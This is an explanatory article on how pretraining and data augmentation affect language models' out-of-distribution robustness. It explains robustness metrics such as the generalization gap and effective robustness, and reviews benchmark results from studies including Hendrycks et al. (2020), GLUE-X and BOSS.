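# Pretraining versus augmentation as sources of out-of-distribution robustness in language models

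## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

Out-of-distribution robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy on data unlike its training data. In language tasks, the new text usually differs in subject, style or date. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews may be used on reviews of kitchen equipment, or a system trained on tweets from 2015 may have to label tweets from 2020. Accuracy usually falls in such cases. Most research on remedies has focused on pretraining, which trains a model on a very large and varied body of text before it learns any particular task, and augmentation, which adds altered or artificial examples to the task's own training set.

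### Language models before and after pretraining

Modern language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns from a large general corpus, usually by predicting hidden or upcoming words, which requires no human labels. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a task by training it further on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative, or questions with their answers. Some developers add continued pretraining between the two, which resumes the word prediction on unlabelled text from the domain or period where the model will be used. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) treats this sequence as the field's common pipeline, with the middle step optional.

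Large models can also perform a task without further training. For in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model's weights don't change. Zero-shot use works the same way but without the examples.

Among older systems, a bag-of-words model counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Others use word vectors, such as word2vec and GloVe, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. A second network then combines the vectors. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary, while a convolutional network applies small filters to groups of neighbouring words. Word vectors are learned from large unlabelled corpora, so these systems had some pretraining, but only of single words; the network that combined them was trained from scratch.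 In the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, pretraining covers the whole network. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared all these older types with pretrained transformers such as BERT and its more heavily trained successor RoBERTa.

### Natural distribution shift

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the task's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. A shift between them is natural when it arises in the world, through a change of subject, medium, author or date. Researchers have not settled on a definition of "domain". Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) define it in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* as a joint probability distribution over inputs and correct outputs, so a domain shift is any change in that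 distribution between training and use.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) measures robustness to a change of domain. It repeats the construction of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions whose answers are spans of Wikipedia passages, on text from other sources and tests more than 100 existing models on the results. The models' average F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. The researchers also answered about a thousand questions per test set themselves, and their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the new passages were not much harder for people.

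Genre changes when a model learns natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) from transcribed telephone calls and is then tested on letters. Text also changes over time. Luu and colleagues found that over five years a classifier predicting American politicians' party from their tweets could lose as much as 40 F1 points, compared with about one point for a classifier predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews. Adversarial attack is a separate problem, in which someone searches for alterations that make a model fail, and resistance to it may not carry over to ordinary text from a new source.

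Robustness research normally gives the model no access to the target data, labelled or not, a condition that *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) sets out. Continued pretraining on target text breaks that condition. It serves a different practical need, helping developers who already know where their model will be used.

### The families of augmentation

*A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP* (2021) defines augmentation as any strategy that makes training examples more diverse without collecting new data. Suppose the training set contains a positive film review: "The plot was gripping from start to finish."

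- Word edits swap, delete or insert single words by rule, so that "gripping" becomes "absorbing".
- Paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence and keeps its meaning, through a language model or through back-translation (into another language and back again).
- Masked-word resampling hides a word and has a language model fill the slot from context, so that "plot" may come back as "story".
- Counterfactual edits change as little as possible while reversing the label: "tedious" replaces "gripping", and the review becomes negative.
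- Model-written examples need no original sentence, because a large language model composes new labelled reviews on request.

Each method can fail in its own way. Hand-written rules are quick to apply but tend to suit one task and transfer poorly to others, according to *Mitigating Data Scarcity for Large Language Models* (2023). Resampling a word can change a text's sentiment and make its original label wrong. Counterfactual edits have the narrower purpose of showing which cues a model relies on. They change the label while holding other cues constant, as *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes for true and false news.

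Augmentation tools have also changed. Synonym swaps and back-translation long predate large language models, but *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) traces a steady move towards generative models as tasks came to need more varied and realistic examples. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate paraphrases, one or several per request. Because this kind of augmentation relies on a pretrained model, some of what it adds may come from that model's pretraining.

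### The generalization gap and its faults

The simplest measure of robustness is the generalization gap, which is a model's ID score minus its OOD score. A small gap can look like robustness, but a weak model can also have one because its ID score is already low. For example, a classifier that guesses at random between two equally common labels scores about 50% on both ID and OOD data, so its gap is about zero.

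Real comparisons show a milder version of the same fault. Hendrycks and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on IMDb, which contains long film reviews by ordinary viewers, and tested them on SST-2, which contains short extracts from professional critics. The bag-of-words model's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.3%, a gap of 7.6 points, while that of a convolutional network on GloVe vectors fell from 91.0% to 80.0%, or about 11 points. The bag-of-words model ranks first by gap, even though the convolutional network was more accurate on both kinds of review.

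A second fault of the gap is that the new domain may simply be harder. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on each of two others. If it had been trained on the first of these, it would have scored 80 there, so the shift itself lowered the score by only 5 points. If it had been trained on the second, it would have scored only 70 there, 5 points less than it did after training on its original domain. Calderon and colleagues call the ordinary gap the source drop, and the shortfall against a model trained on the new domain the target drop. The source drop equals the target drop plus the difference between the two in-domain scores. Across more than 14,000 shifts and 21 models, they found that a move to a harder domain could often account for a large source drop.

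Measuring the target drop requires labelled training data from the target domain, which a developer facing an unforeseen shift does not have. Researchers can obtain such data for an experiment, and the idea extends to chat models, whose answers have no single correct form. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) split real prompts sent to OpenAI's models by date, user group and place. The study fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model on prompts from the target group and another on prompts from elsewhere, then had GPT-4o judge their answers side by side. The copy trained on prompts from elsewhere lost 73% of these comparisons on average. That figure measures how often the other copy won, not how much better its answers were.

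### Effective robustness

Suppose one model scores 80% in distribution (ID) and 75% out of distribution (OOD), and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher OOD score but also the larger gap between its two scores. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used this pair to introduce effective robustness, which compares a model's OOD accuracy with that expected of an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy.

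The comparison depends on a pattern known as accuracy on the line, in which models plotted by ID and OOD accuracy often fall close to a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documented this pattern for a range of image datasets. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of training data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it. The SQuAD models showed a similar pattern, with linear fits explaining between 89% and 99% of the variation in their scores on the four new test sets.

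The line is straighter when the axes are rescaled. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and a gain of one point means more at 98% than at 60%. The logit function, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), stretches the interval between 0 and 1 over the whole number line; the probit, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, does nearly the same. Researchers fit a line to a set of baseline models on this scale and convert its predictions back into ordinary accuracies. With β for the resulting curve, the effective robustness of a model f is

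ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

Suppose the fitted trend is logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.8. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a logit of ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 1.40, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80.2%. If the model reaches 85% on the OOD test, its effective robustness is about 4.8 points. On the same trend, the model with 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy scores nearly 11 points above its predicted 64.3%, and the one with 90% ID and 76% OOD accuracy scores about 4 points below its predicted 80.2%.

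The trend also shows the problem with the raw gap, which can differ by a factor of more than three between models that have no effective robustness. A model exactly on this line has a gap of 9.9 points at 20% ID accuracy, 19 at 50%, 9.8 at 90% and 5.5 at 95%.

A model can be well above the line and still have low OOD accuracy, as Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that a remedy brings to a given model, and count a remedy as useful only if it improves both.

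### What the baseline does to the number

Effective robustness depends on which models β is fitted to, and studies choose different ones. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) fits the line to models trained from scratch on the task, so a pretrained model's distance above it estimates what pretraining contributed. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) fits the line to models that were already pretrained and then fully fine-tuned. Any robustness these models share is part of the baseline, so effective robustness reflects only what another method adds or removes.

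Suppose that, in the worked example, pretrained and fine-tuned models follow a higher line, logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.5, which predicts 84.5% OOD accuracy at 90% ID accuracy. Against this baseline, the same model, with its 85% OOD accuracy, has an effective robustness of 0.5 points instead of 4.8. Such a line is plausible for text. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), language models with different pretraining corpora fell on a common line after fine-tuning, in both question answering and text classification. A score near zero against such a baseline doesn't show that pretraining has no effect, because the baseline models are pretrained too.

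The choice of ID test set can also change which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ranking reversed with a YFCC test. A model scores lower on an ID test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts a lower OOD accuracy, which the model can exceed more easily. The paper proposes predicting OOD accuracy from several ID tests at once, one for each training source. It studied only image models, but the same caution applies to zero-shot language models, since the supposed ID data were never their training data for the task.

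The linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy does not always hold. Miller, Taori and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the slope, so that better ID accuracy goes with worse OOD accuracy. Averaging over a whole test set can hide such reversals. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard OOD test sets for subsets where the slope is negative, and some of the subsets they found covered more than half of the test set.

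A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. In natural language inference, for example, two sentences that share many words are often labelled as one following from the other, so a model can learn to count shared words. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading OOD datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and concluded that most still show accuracy on the line because the shift leaves harmful spurious correlations in place. This matters when comparing pretraining with augmentation, because counterfactual augmentation is designed to break such correlations and has little to correct on a test where they still hold.

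## How much less do pretrained models lose when domain or genre changes?

Later papers commonly cite the 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues for the claim that pretraining makes language models more robust. Some of the differences it found are very large. When the researchers moved a sentence-similarity task from photograph captions to video captions, an LSTM lost half its score and RoBERTa lost nothing. But on restaurant reviews, some of the older models lost as little as RoBERTa did.

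### The 2020 benchmark

The study covers seven datasets and thirteen models. Five of the datasets record the source or subject of each text, so the researchers could train on one part and test on another. They divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, Amazon reviews by type of product, ReCoRD reading-comprehension questions by news outlet (CNN or the Daily Mail), MNLI inference pairs by genre and STS-B sentence pairs by source. The other two, IMDb and SST-2, both contain film reviews, so the researchers used each as the OOD test for models trained on the other.

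The older models are a bag-of-words model, a question-answering system built on GloVe, and six combinations of word2vec or GloVe vectors with an averaging, LSTM or convolutional network. The pretrained transformers are two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT). Some models were not run on every test.

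The table gives some of the results, with the ID score first and the OOD score second. The two sentence-similarity columns give the correlation, multiplied by 100, between model and human ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning. Images and MSRvid contain captions, while Headlines and MSRpar contain news text. The film-review columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model | Similarity: Images → MSRvid | Similarity: Headlines → MSRpar | Reviews: IMDb → SST-2 | Reviews: SST-2 → IMDb |
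|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 39.7 → 4.4 | 26.8 → 10.1 | 85.9 → 78.3 | 80.6 → 73.9 |
| LSTM on word2vec | 75.7 → 38.3 | 66.2 → −1.9 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 87.5 → 78.0 |
| Convolutional network on GloVe | 81.8 → 57.8 | 69.6 → 10.9 | 91.0 → 80.0 | 84.8 → 81.0 |
| BERT Large | 92.8 → 90.5 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 93.6 → 88.3 |
| RoBERTa | 94.2 → 94.3 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 94.3 → 91.0 | 95.6 → 92.8 |

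Higher ID accuracy doesn't explain all of the advantage. BERT Base, the smaller BERT, scored 91.8% on IMDb, and three older models scored between 91.0% and 91.3%. On SST-2, BERT Base scored 87.6% and the older models scored between 79.9% and 83.0%. Because the four models had nearly the same accuracy on IMDb, the gap of 5 to 8 points on SST-2 is close to a direct measurement of effective robustness.

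Changes of genre in natural language inference had little effect on the pretrained models. BERT Base, fine-tuned on transcribed telephone calls, scored 81.4% on other calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. RoBERTa scored between 89.4% and 90.0% on all three. DistilBERT lost the most, at 1.9 points.

The study also tested whether classifiers become less confident on text unrelated to their task. The researchers gave SST-2 sentiment classifiers newsgroup posts, image captions and other such text, and set a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of it. At that threshold, BERT Large also wrongly flagged an average of 30.5% of the film reviews, RoBERTa 43.0% and the word2vec LSTM 92.2%. Random guessing would flag 95%. The pretrained models were clearly better than the LSTM, though RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, was worse than BERT.

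### Where the advantage is small or unclear

Pretraining helped much less on Yelp. Averaged over the twelve pairs of cuisines, RoBERTa and the convolutional network on word2vec each lost just under one point. RoBERTa was still more accurate. After training on reviews of American restaurants, it scored 90.8% on Chinese ones, and the convolutional network scored 88.6%. Reviews of different cuisines use mostly the same language, so a reasonably good model loses little accuracy. The weakest older model, which averages GloVe vectors, still lost 3.9 points.

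From SST-2 to IMDb, BERT Large lost 5.3 points and the convolutional network on GloVe lost 3.8, although BERT Large scored higher on both datasets. The ranking reverses on the target drop, which compares each model with a copy trained on IMDb. BERT Large fell 4.6 points short of its copy, and the convolutional network fell 10 points short. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the accuracy predicted from its ID accuracy. A straight line through the seven older models, on the logit scale, predicts an OOD accuracy of 87.7% for BERT Large and 90.3% for RoBERTa, which actually scored 88.3% and 92.8%. The estimate is uncertain because the line rests on only seven models and extends well beyond them, but it suggests that BERT Large gained very little beyond what its higher ID accuracy would predict.

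Differences in test difficulty distort the ReCoRD results. Models trained on CNN questions usually scored lower on Daily Mail questions, but most models trained on the Daily Mail scored higher on CNN, which suggests that the Daily Mail questions are harder. The GloVe-based system, the only older model on this test, scored 39.0 on CNN and 29.7 on the Daily Mail when trained on CNN. Training on the Daily Mail raised its Daily Mail score only to 30.8, so its target drop was 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 for BERT Large and 0.8 for RoBERTa. Once difficulty is accounted for, the older model lost so little that pretraining could barely reduce the loss.

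Difficulty explains much less of RoBERTa's 15.8-point loss from Headlines to MSRpar. When RoBERTa was trained on MSRpar, it scored 86.8 there, 4.5 points below its score on Headlines. The other 11.3 points come from the shift itself. BERT Base also did badly on some distant pairs of Amazon categories. It transferred well among men's, women's and baby clothing, but its accuracy fell sharply when it was trained on baby clothing and tested on music.

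The Amazon and MNLI results show that a pretrained model can be stable across genres or related products, but they include no older models, so they can't show how much of that stability came from pretraining. In multi-genre datasets such as MNLI, annotators also follow the same instructions for every genre, so the task changes less than it would between independently built datasets.

In other studies, pretraining gave no visible protection against some shifts. *BloomNet* (2021) classified learning objectives by the kind of thinking they require. Its pretrained transformers and the older models both lost about 20% on data from a new source. The paper suggests that this happened because the two sources were very different.

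Robustness to a new domain also doesn't imply robustness to faulty training labels. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, trained ten of the same models on film reviews with some of the labels flipped. With 30% of labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 88.7%, while the word2vec LSTM's fell from 86.3% to 82.9%. The paper ranks transformers as less robust because their accuracy changes more. Like the generalization gap, this measure can rank a model as less robust even when it remains more accurate, as RoBERTa did here.

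### Architecture or pretraining?

Hendrycks and colleagues included no transformer trained from scratch. Their transformers differ from the older models in both architecture and pretraining, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two made the difference. For sentence similarity, the models also differ in how they process the sentences. The older models encode each sentence separately and compare the results, whereas BERT is usually fine-tuned with both sentences in a single input.

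How a model reads sentence pairs can greatly affect its score. In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) found that pretrained convolutional networks scored about 75% on MNLI, against 84% for pretrained transformers. Adding one layer that let the two sentences interact raised the convolutional networks to about 83%. These are in-distribution scores, but they suggest that some of the large differences in the sentence-similarity columns may come from how the models read sentence pairs.

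Transformers without pretraining can fail badly in a new domain. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German-to-English systems on medical text and tested them on software text, the Koran, law and film subtitles. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The transformer fell from 61.5 on medical text to an average of 11.7 on the other domains. An older statistical system that assembles translations from stored phrases fell from 58.4 to 11.8. A transformer trained on all five domains averaged 35.4 on the same four tests, so much higher scores were possible. In a manual check, 35% of the first transformer's translations in the new domains were fluent but unfaithful to the original, compared with 4% of the statistical system's.

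The same control is harder to run on the tasks in the 2020 benchmark, because a transformer trained from scratch may not learn them at all, and the generalization gap would mean little if ID scores were very low. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (Krishna, Garg and colleagues, 2022), a RoBERTa-sized transformer with random initial weights scored 31.8% on MNLI, about the same as guessing among three labels. A smaller transformer reached an F1 score of 15.8 on SQuAD, compared with 76.0 with pretraining.

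Parsing, the task of recovering a sentence's grammatical structure, is a better comparison because parsers learn it well without pretraining. Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, trained a parser on the Wall Street Journal with and without BERT. Both versions use self-attention, the core transformer mechanism that lets each word draw information from every other word. The table gives their F1 scores on the Journal and on three new kinds of text.

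| Test text | Without BERT | With BERT | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal (ID) | 93.3 | 95.6 | 35% |
| Brown (mixed genres) | 88.0 | 93.1 | 42% |
| Genia (biomedical) | 82.7 | 87.5 | 28% |
| English web text | 82.2 | 88.7 | 37% |

BERT gained more points out of domain than in domain, and the gap between the Journal and web text shrank from 11.1 to 6.9 points. But it removed a similar share of the errors in every domain, and the gains were also similar on the logit scale, at 0.46 for the Journal and between 0.39 and 0.61 for the other texts. This is roughly the pattern expected from movement along a single trend line, so BERT made the parser much better in every domain but gave it little effective robustness. BERT also made the parser much larger, so even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of pretraining. When Fried and colleagues added BERT to a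 different parser for Chinese, it removed half of the errors in the original domain but only a quarter in broadcast conversations.

Pretraining can also help without a transformer. ELMo is an LSTM language model whose whole network is pretrained, so it represents each word in context. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, compared it with BERT as a source of word representations for a system that finds names of people, places and organisations. They trained the system on news and tested it on OntoNotes, which spans several genres, and on WNUT, a collection of tweets and online comments. Compared with GloVe vectors plus spelling information, ELMo raised F1 by 1.9 points on the original news data, 5.5 on OntoNotes and 13.8 on WNUT, while BERT raised it by 0.6, 7.1 and 10.4 points.

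Unlike in parsing, BERT's benefit was larger out of domain even as a share of errors. It removed 6% of errors on news, 32% on OntoNotes and 14% on WNUT. BERT and ELMo both helped most in the genres furthest from news, adding about 10 points on web text and about 2 on broadcast news. ELMo's first layer, which builds each word from its characters without using the neighbouring words, accounted for 10.4 of ELMo's 13.8-point gain on WNUT, where unfamiliar spellings are common.

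ELMo and DistilBERT were also close in sentiment classification. *Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification* (Büyüköz, 2020) trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on consumer product reviews. Averaged over several set-ups, ELMo fell from 77.9 to 66.8 and DistilBERT from 79.5 to 68.8. Two simple classifiers without pretraining fell further, naive Bayes from 78 to 57 and a support vector machine from 77 to 62. The ID scores were almost equal, so this is further evidence of effective robustness, and ELMo, an LSTM, showed most of it. The advantage nearly disappeared when the models learned to recognise reports of protests in Indian news and were tested on Chinese news. Naive Bayes scored 73 there and ELMo averaged 73.4.

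Tay and colleagues come closest to varying architecture and pretraining independently. They trained a transformer and three kinds of convolutional network, each with and without pretraining. On SST-2, the transformer scored 78.4% without pretraining, below all three convolutional networks, which scored between 79.0% and 82.8%. With pretraining, all four scored about 92%. But most of their tests are in distribution. In their one OOD test, models had to interpret new combinations of familiar words and grammatical structures. The transformer scored 77.5% and the convolutional networks 76.9%.

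Together, these experiments make pretraining a more likely source of the 2020 advantage than the transformer architecture. They don't show how much each contributed, because none of them trains both transformers and non-transformers with and without pretraining and then tests them all on a different domain.

### Newer encoders and large language models

More recent tests mostly compare pretrained models with one another, so they show how much performance these models still lose, but not how much pretraining reduces that loss. In sentiment classification, *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) found almost identical gaps for RoBERTa and BERT on hotel reviews, 0.060 and 0.059 in F1 on a scale of 0 to 1. The paper treats RoBERTa's larger gap as a sign that it exploits more domain-specific shortcuts, but a difference of 0.001 is too small to support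 that. The similar gaps do show that RoBERTa's advantage over BERT in the 2020 benchmark doesn't carry over to every change of domain.

Pretrained models can differ from one another by much more than this. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) fine-tuned five transformers to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them on text from other language models. Scores give the probability that a detector ranks a machine-written text above a human one, so 0.5 is chance. Within the original domain, RoBERTa scored at least 0.976 on text from every unseen language model. In a new domain, a collection of simple explanations called ELI5, DeBERTa scored between 0.499 and 0.607, while ELECTRA scored between 0.910 and 0.968. Since all the detectors were pretrained transformers, knowing that a model is one is little help in predicting how well it will transfer.

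Results in natural language inference also depend on the kind of shift. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews work in which BERT's accuracy fell significantly on inference pairs unlike its training data, and other work in which RoBERTa lost only about 2% when the subdomain changed.

A newer encoder can still lose accuracy when the domain changes in specialised text. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and several other encoders with ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, and chose ModernBERT as the best both in and out of domain. When the researchers moved it from one group of patients to another, its accuracy on a three-class task was only 0.40. Full fine-tuning on the new group raised accuracy to 0.69, so the target drop was 29 points.

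*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the 2020 result as evidence of a general improvement over earlier architectures, but lists long inputs and multi-turn conversations among the shifts that still cause problems for large language models. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) fine-tuned models with between one and two billion parameters on Italian medical tasks and tested them on six datasets not used in training. Fine-tuning improved their scores on the new datasets, but by much less than on the familiar ones. They still scored lower than Qwen3-32B, a far larger model given only four examples in its prompt.

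## Does the advantage hold on harder tests and after fine-tuning?

Many of the shifts in the 2020 benchmark were mild, and some common pairs of training and test data are no longer hard for newer models. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that more work on several of these pairs is unlikely to help researchers understand OOD robustness better. It also shows that models still do badly on contrast sets, in which a small edit to an example changes its correct label.

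Larger studies from 2022 and 2023 used more test sets and harder ones, and fine-tuned pretrained models lost a lot of accuracy on them. Models that were only prompted often lost less accuracy, but this doesn't mean that fine-tuning made models worse on new data.

### Question answering on 15 other datasets

Awadalla and colleagues compared more than 350 question-answering models, ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset and tested the models on 15 others, including CNN articles, medical papers, school textbooks, film plots and English exams from China.

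Fine-tuning a model for this task usually adds an output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, then updates all the weights. Models fine-tuned this way followed a single trend between SQuAD score and average OOD score. The trend was the same for encoders such as BERT, which read the whole text at once, decoders such as GPT-2, which predict text from left to right, and models such as T5 that combine the two. Larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 weren't consistently more robust than smaller ones after accounting for their SQuAD scores. But the three types of model were pretrained on different corpora, which could have masked an effect of architecture.

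Parameter-efficient tuning and adversarial training, which might have improved robustness, left the models on the same trend. Parameter-efficient tuning keeps most of the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small number of others, which might preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. The adversarial training methods tested, RXF and FreeLB, slightly alter the model's internal representation of a text and train the model to give the same answer. This resembles augmentation because each altered representation acts as a modified copy of a training example.

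Most of the models above the trend were only prompted, with zero, one or four examples from SQuAD. At the same SQuAD score, they did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models, but their SQuAD scores were usually lower. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points above the best in-context model on SQuAD, while their OOD scores were similar. Zero-shot models also never trained on SQuAD, so they had no advantage there that could shrink on other datasets.

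### What fine-tuning takes away

Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned models to write out the answer in the same format as a prompt. With few training examples, these models kept some of the robustness of zero-shot use, and two large decoders, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B, kept the most. As the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the decoders' SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell. The researchers relate this to earlier results, including those of Andreassen and colleagues on image models, in which fine-tuning made a model too specialised in its new task.

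Effective robustness can fall even as OOD accuracy rises. The trend from the earlier worked example, logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.8, predicts that a model scoring 50% in distribution will score 31% out of distribution. If the model scores 45% out of distribution before fine-tuning, its effective robustness is 14 points. If fine-tuning raises the two scores to 80% and 68%, the prediction becomes 64.3% and effective robustness falls to 3.7 points, although OOD accuracy has risen by 23 points.

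The advantage of prompting also varied between datasets. On new Wikipedia passages, almost every model scored about as well as it did on SQuAD, so there was little loss to prevent. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with text from Google search results, prompting gave extra robustness only in two large models, GPT-J and OPT 175B. The in-context prompts included only the first 200 tokens (words or parts of words) of each test passage, which may have cut the answers out of some long search results.

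### Comparison with people

Harder data should also lower human scores, so a human baseline helps separate difficulty from a model's failure to transfer. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides one for eight language-understanding tasks with 15 OOD datasets. Annotators received instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 examples from each new one. Their average score fell from 87.1 on the original data to 80.1 on the new data. The best fine-tuned model, ELECTRA-large, started slightly ahead of people but fell further, from 89.2 to 74.6, which left it 5.5 points behind them.

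Nearly half of that final difference comes from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. People scored 59.0 on it and ELECTRA-large scored 37.9. In sentiment analysis on new kinds of review, ELECTRA-large scored higher than people, 94.7 to 92.4. The human scores for three of the eight tasks were provisional, so the overall difference is approximate.

On GLUE-X, fine-tuned models can also differ in out-of-distribution accuracy when their in-distribution scores are the same or nearly the same. ELECTRA-base and T5-base both averaged 85.9 in distribution, but T5-base scored 70.1 out of distribution and ELECTRA-base 67.8. DistilBERT and the smallest T5 were within 0.2 points of each other in distribution but 3.5 points apart out of distribution. These gaps are small compared with the average drop out of distribution, which was about a fifth of the in-distribution score.

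Yang and colleagues also tested linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a final layer. For image models, this can outperform full fine-tuning when the distribution shift is large. On natural language inference, however, RoBERTa-base with linear probing scored low both in and out of distribution. Training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network gave slightly better out-of-distribution results than ordinary fine-tuning.

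### Test sets chosen to be difficult

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) that most earlier tests were too easy, and built a benchmark called BOSS to replace them. It covers sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, natural language inference, question answering and named entity recognition. For each task, they chose a large, varied training set, then looked for three test sets from different sources that had little in common with it and caused a large drop in accuracy.

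Yuan and colleagues measured the similarity between datasets with SimCSE, a model that turns texts into vectors and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Identical datasets score 100. IMDb and SST, the source of SST-2, scored 84.6, which suggests that moving between them is a weak test of robustness. But similarity was a poor guide to how much accuracy a model lost. WANLI, a partly machine-written inference dataset, scored 85.2 for similarity to MNLI, but a T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI fell from 89.4% accuracy on MNLI to 63.3% on WANLI. SNLI, which uses photograph captions, scored only 47.4, yet the same model reached 87.3% on it. Yuan and colleagues kept WANLI in the benchmark and left SNLI out.

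On the final benchmark, the fine-tuned models' scores fell sharply on OOD data. A T5 model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews but 47.4% on DynaSent, a collection of difficult sentences with three possible labels. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.5% on DynaSent without being given any examples. The table compares the two approaches on four of the tasks, listing the score on the training source first and then the average across the three OOD datasets. The fine-tuned model is T5, except in name recognition, where it is DeBERTa.

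| Task and training set | Fine-tuned model | gpt-3.5-turbo, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Amazon reviews) | 90.9 → 57.5 | 85.6 → 73.3 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 89.4 → 45.5 | 68.8 → 48.9 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 93.1 → 50.8 | 81.2 → 54.2 |
| Names (Few-NERD) | 79.9 → 54.2 | 36.5 → 38.3 |

Across all five tasks, the large model, gpt-3.5-turbo, beat the fine-tuned models on eight of the 15 OOD datasets and lost on seven, including all three for name recognition. It may also have seen some of the test data in pretraining.

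Although gpt-3.5-turbo wasn't fine-tuned on Amazon reviews for this test, it scored 12 points lower on the OOD sentiment datasets than on Amazon reviews, which suggests that the OOD datasets are inherently harder. Some of T5's 33-point loss probably has the same cause. Yuan and colleagues also chose the datasets partly because a fine-tuned T5 did badly on them, which biases the comparison against T5. BOSS therefore shows how badly a fine-tuned model can fail, but it doesn't estimate the loss on a typical new dataset.

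### When better ID scores stop helping

Effective robustness usually assumes a steady relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Yuan and colleagues found three common patterns:

- In the linear pattern, OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy.
- In the piecewise pattern, OOD accuracy rises slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. The paper suggests that models first learn spurious correlations in the training data and only later learn more of the task itself.
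- In the V-shaped pattern, OOD accuracy first falls and then rises. It appeared mainly in natural language inference, where a model of middling ability may rely on word overlap before it learns the task itself.

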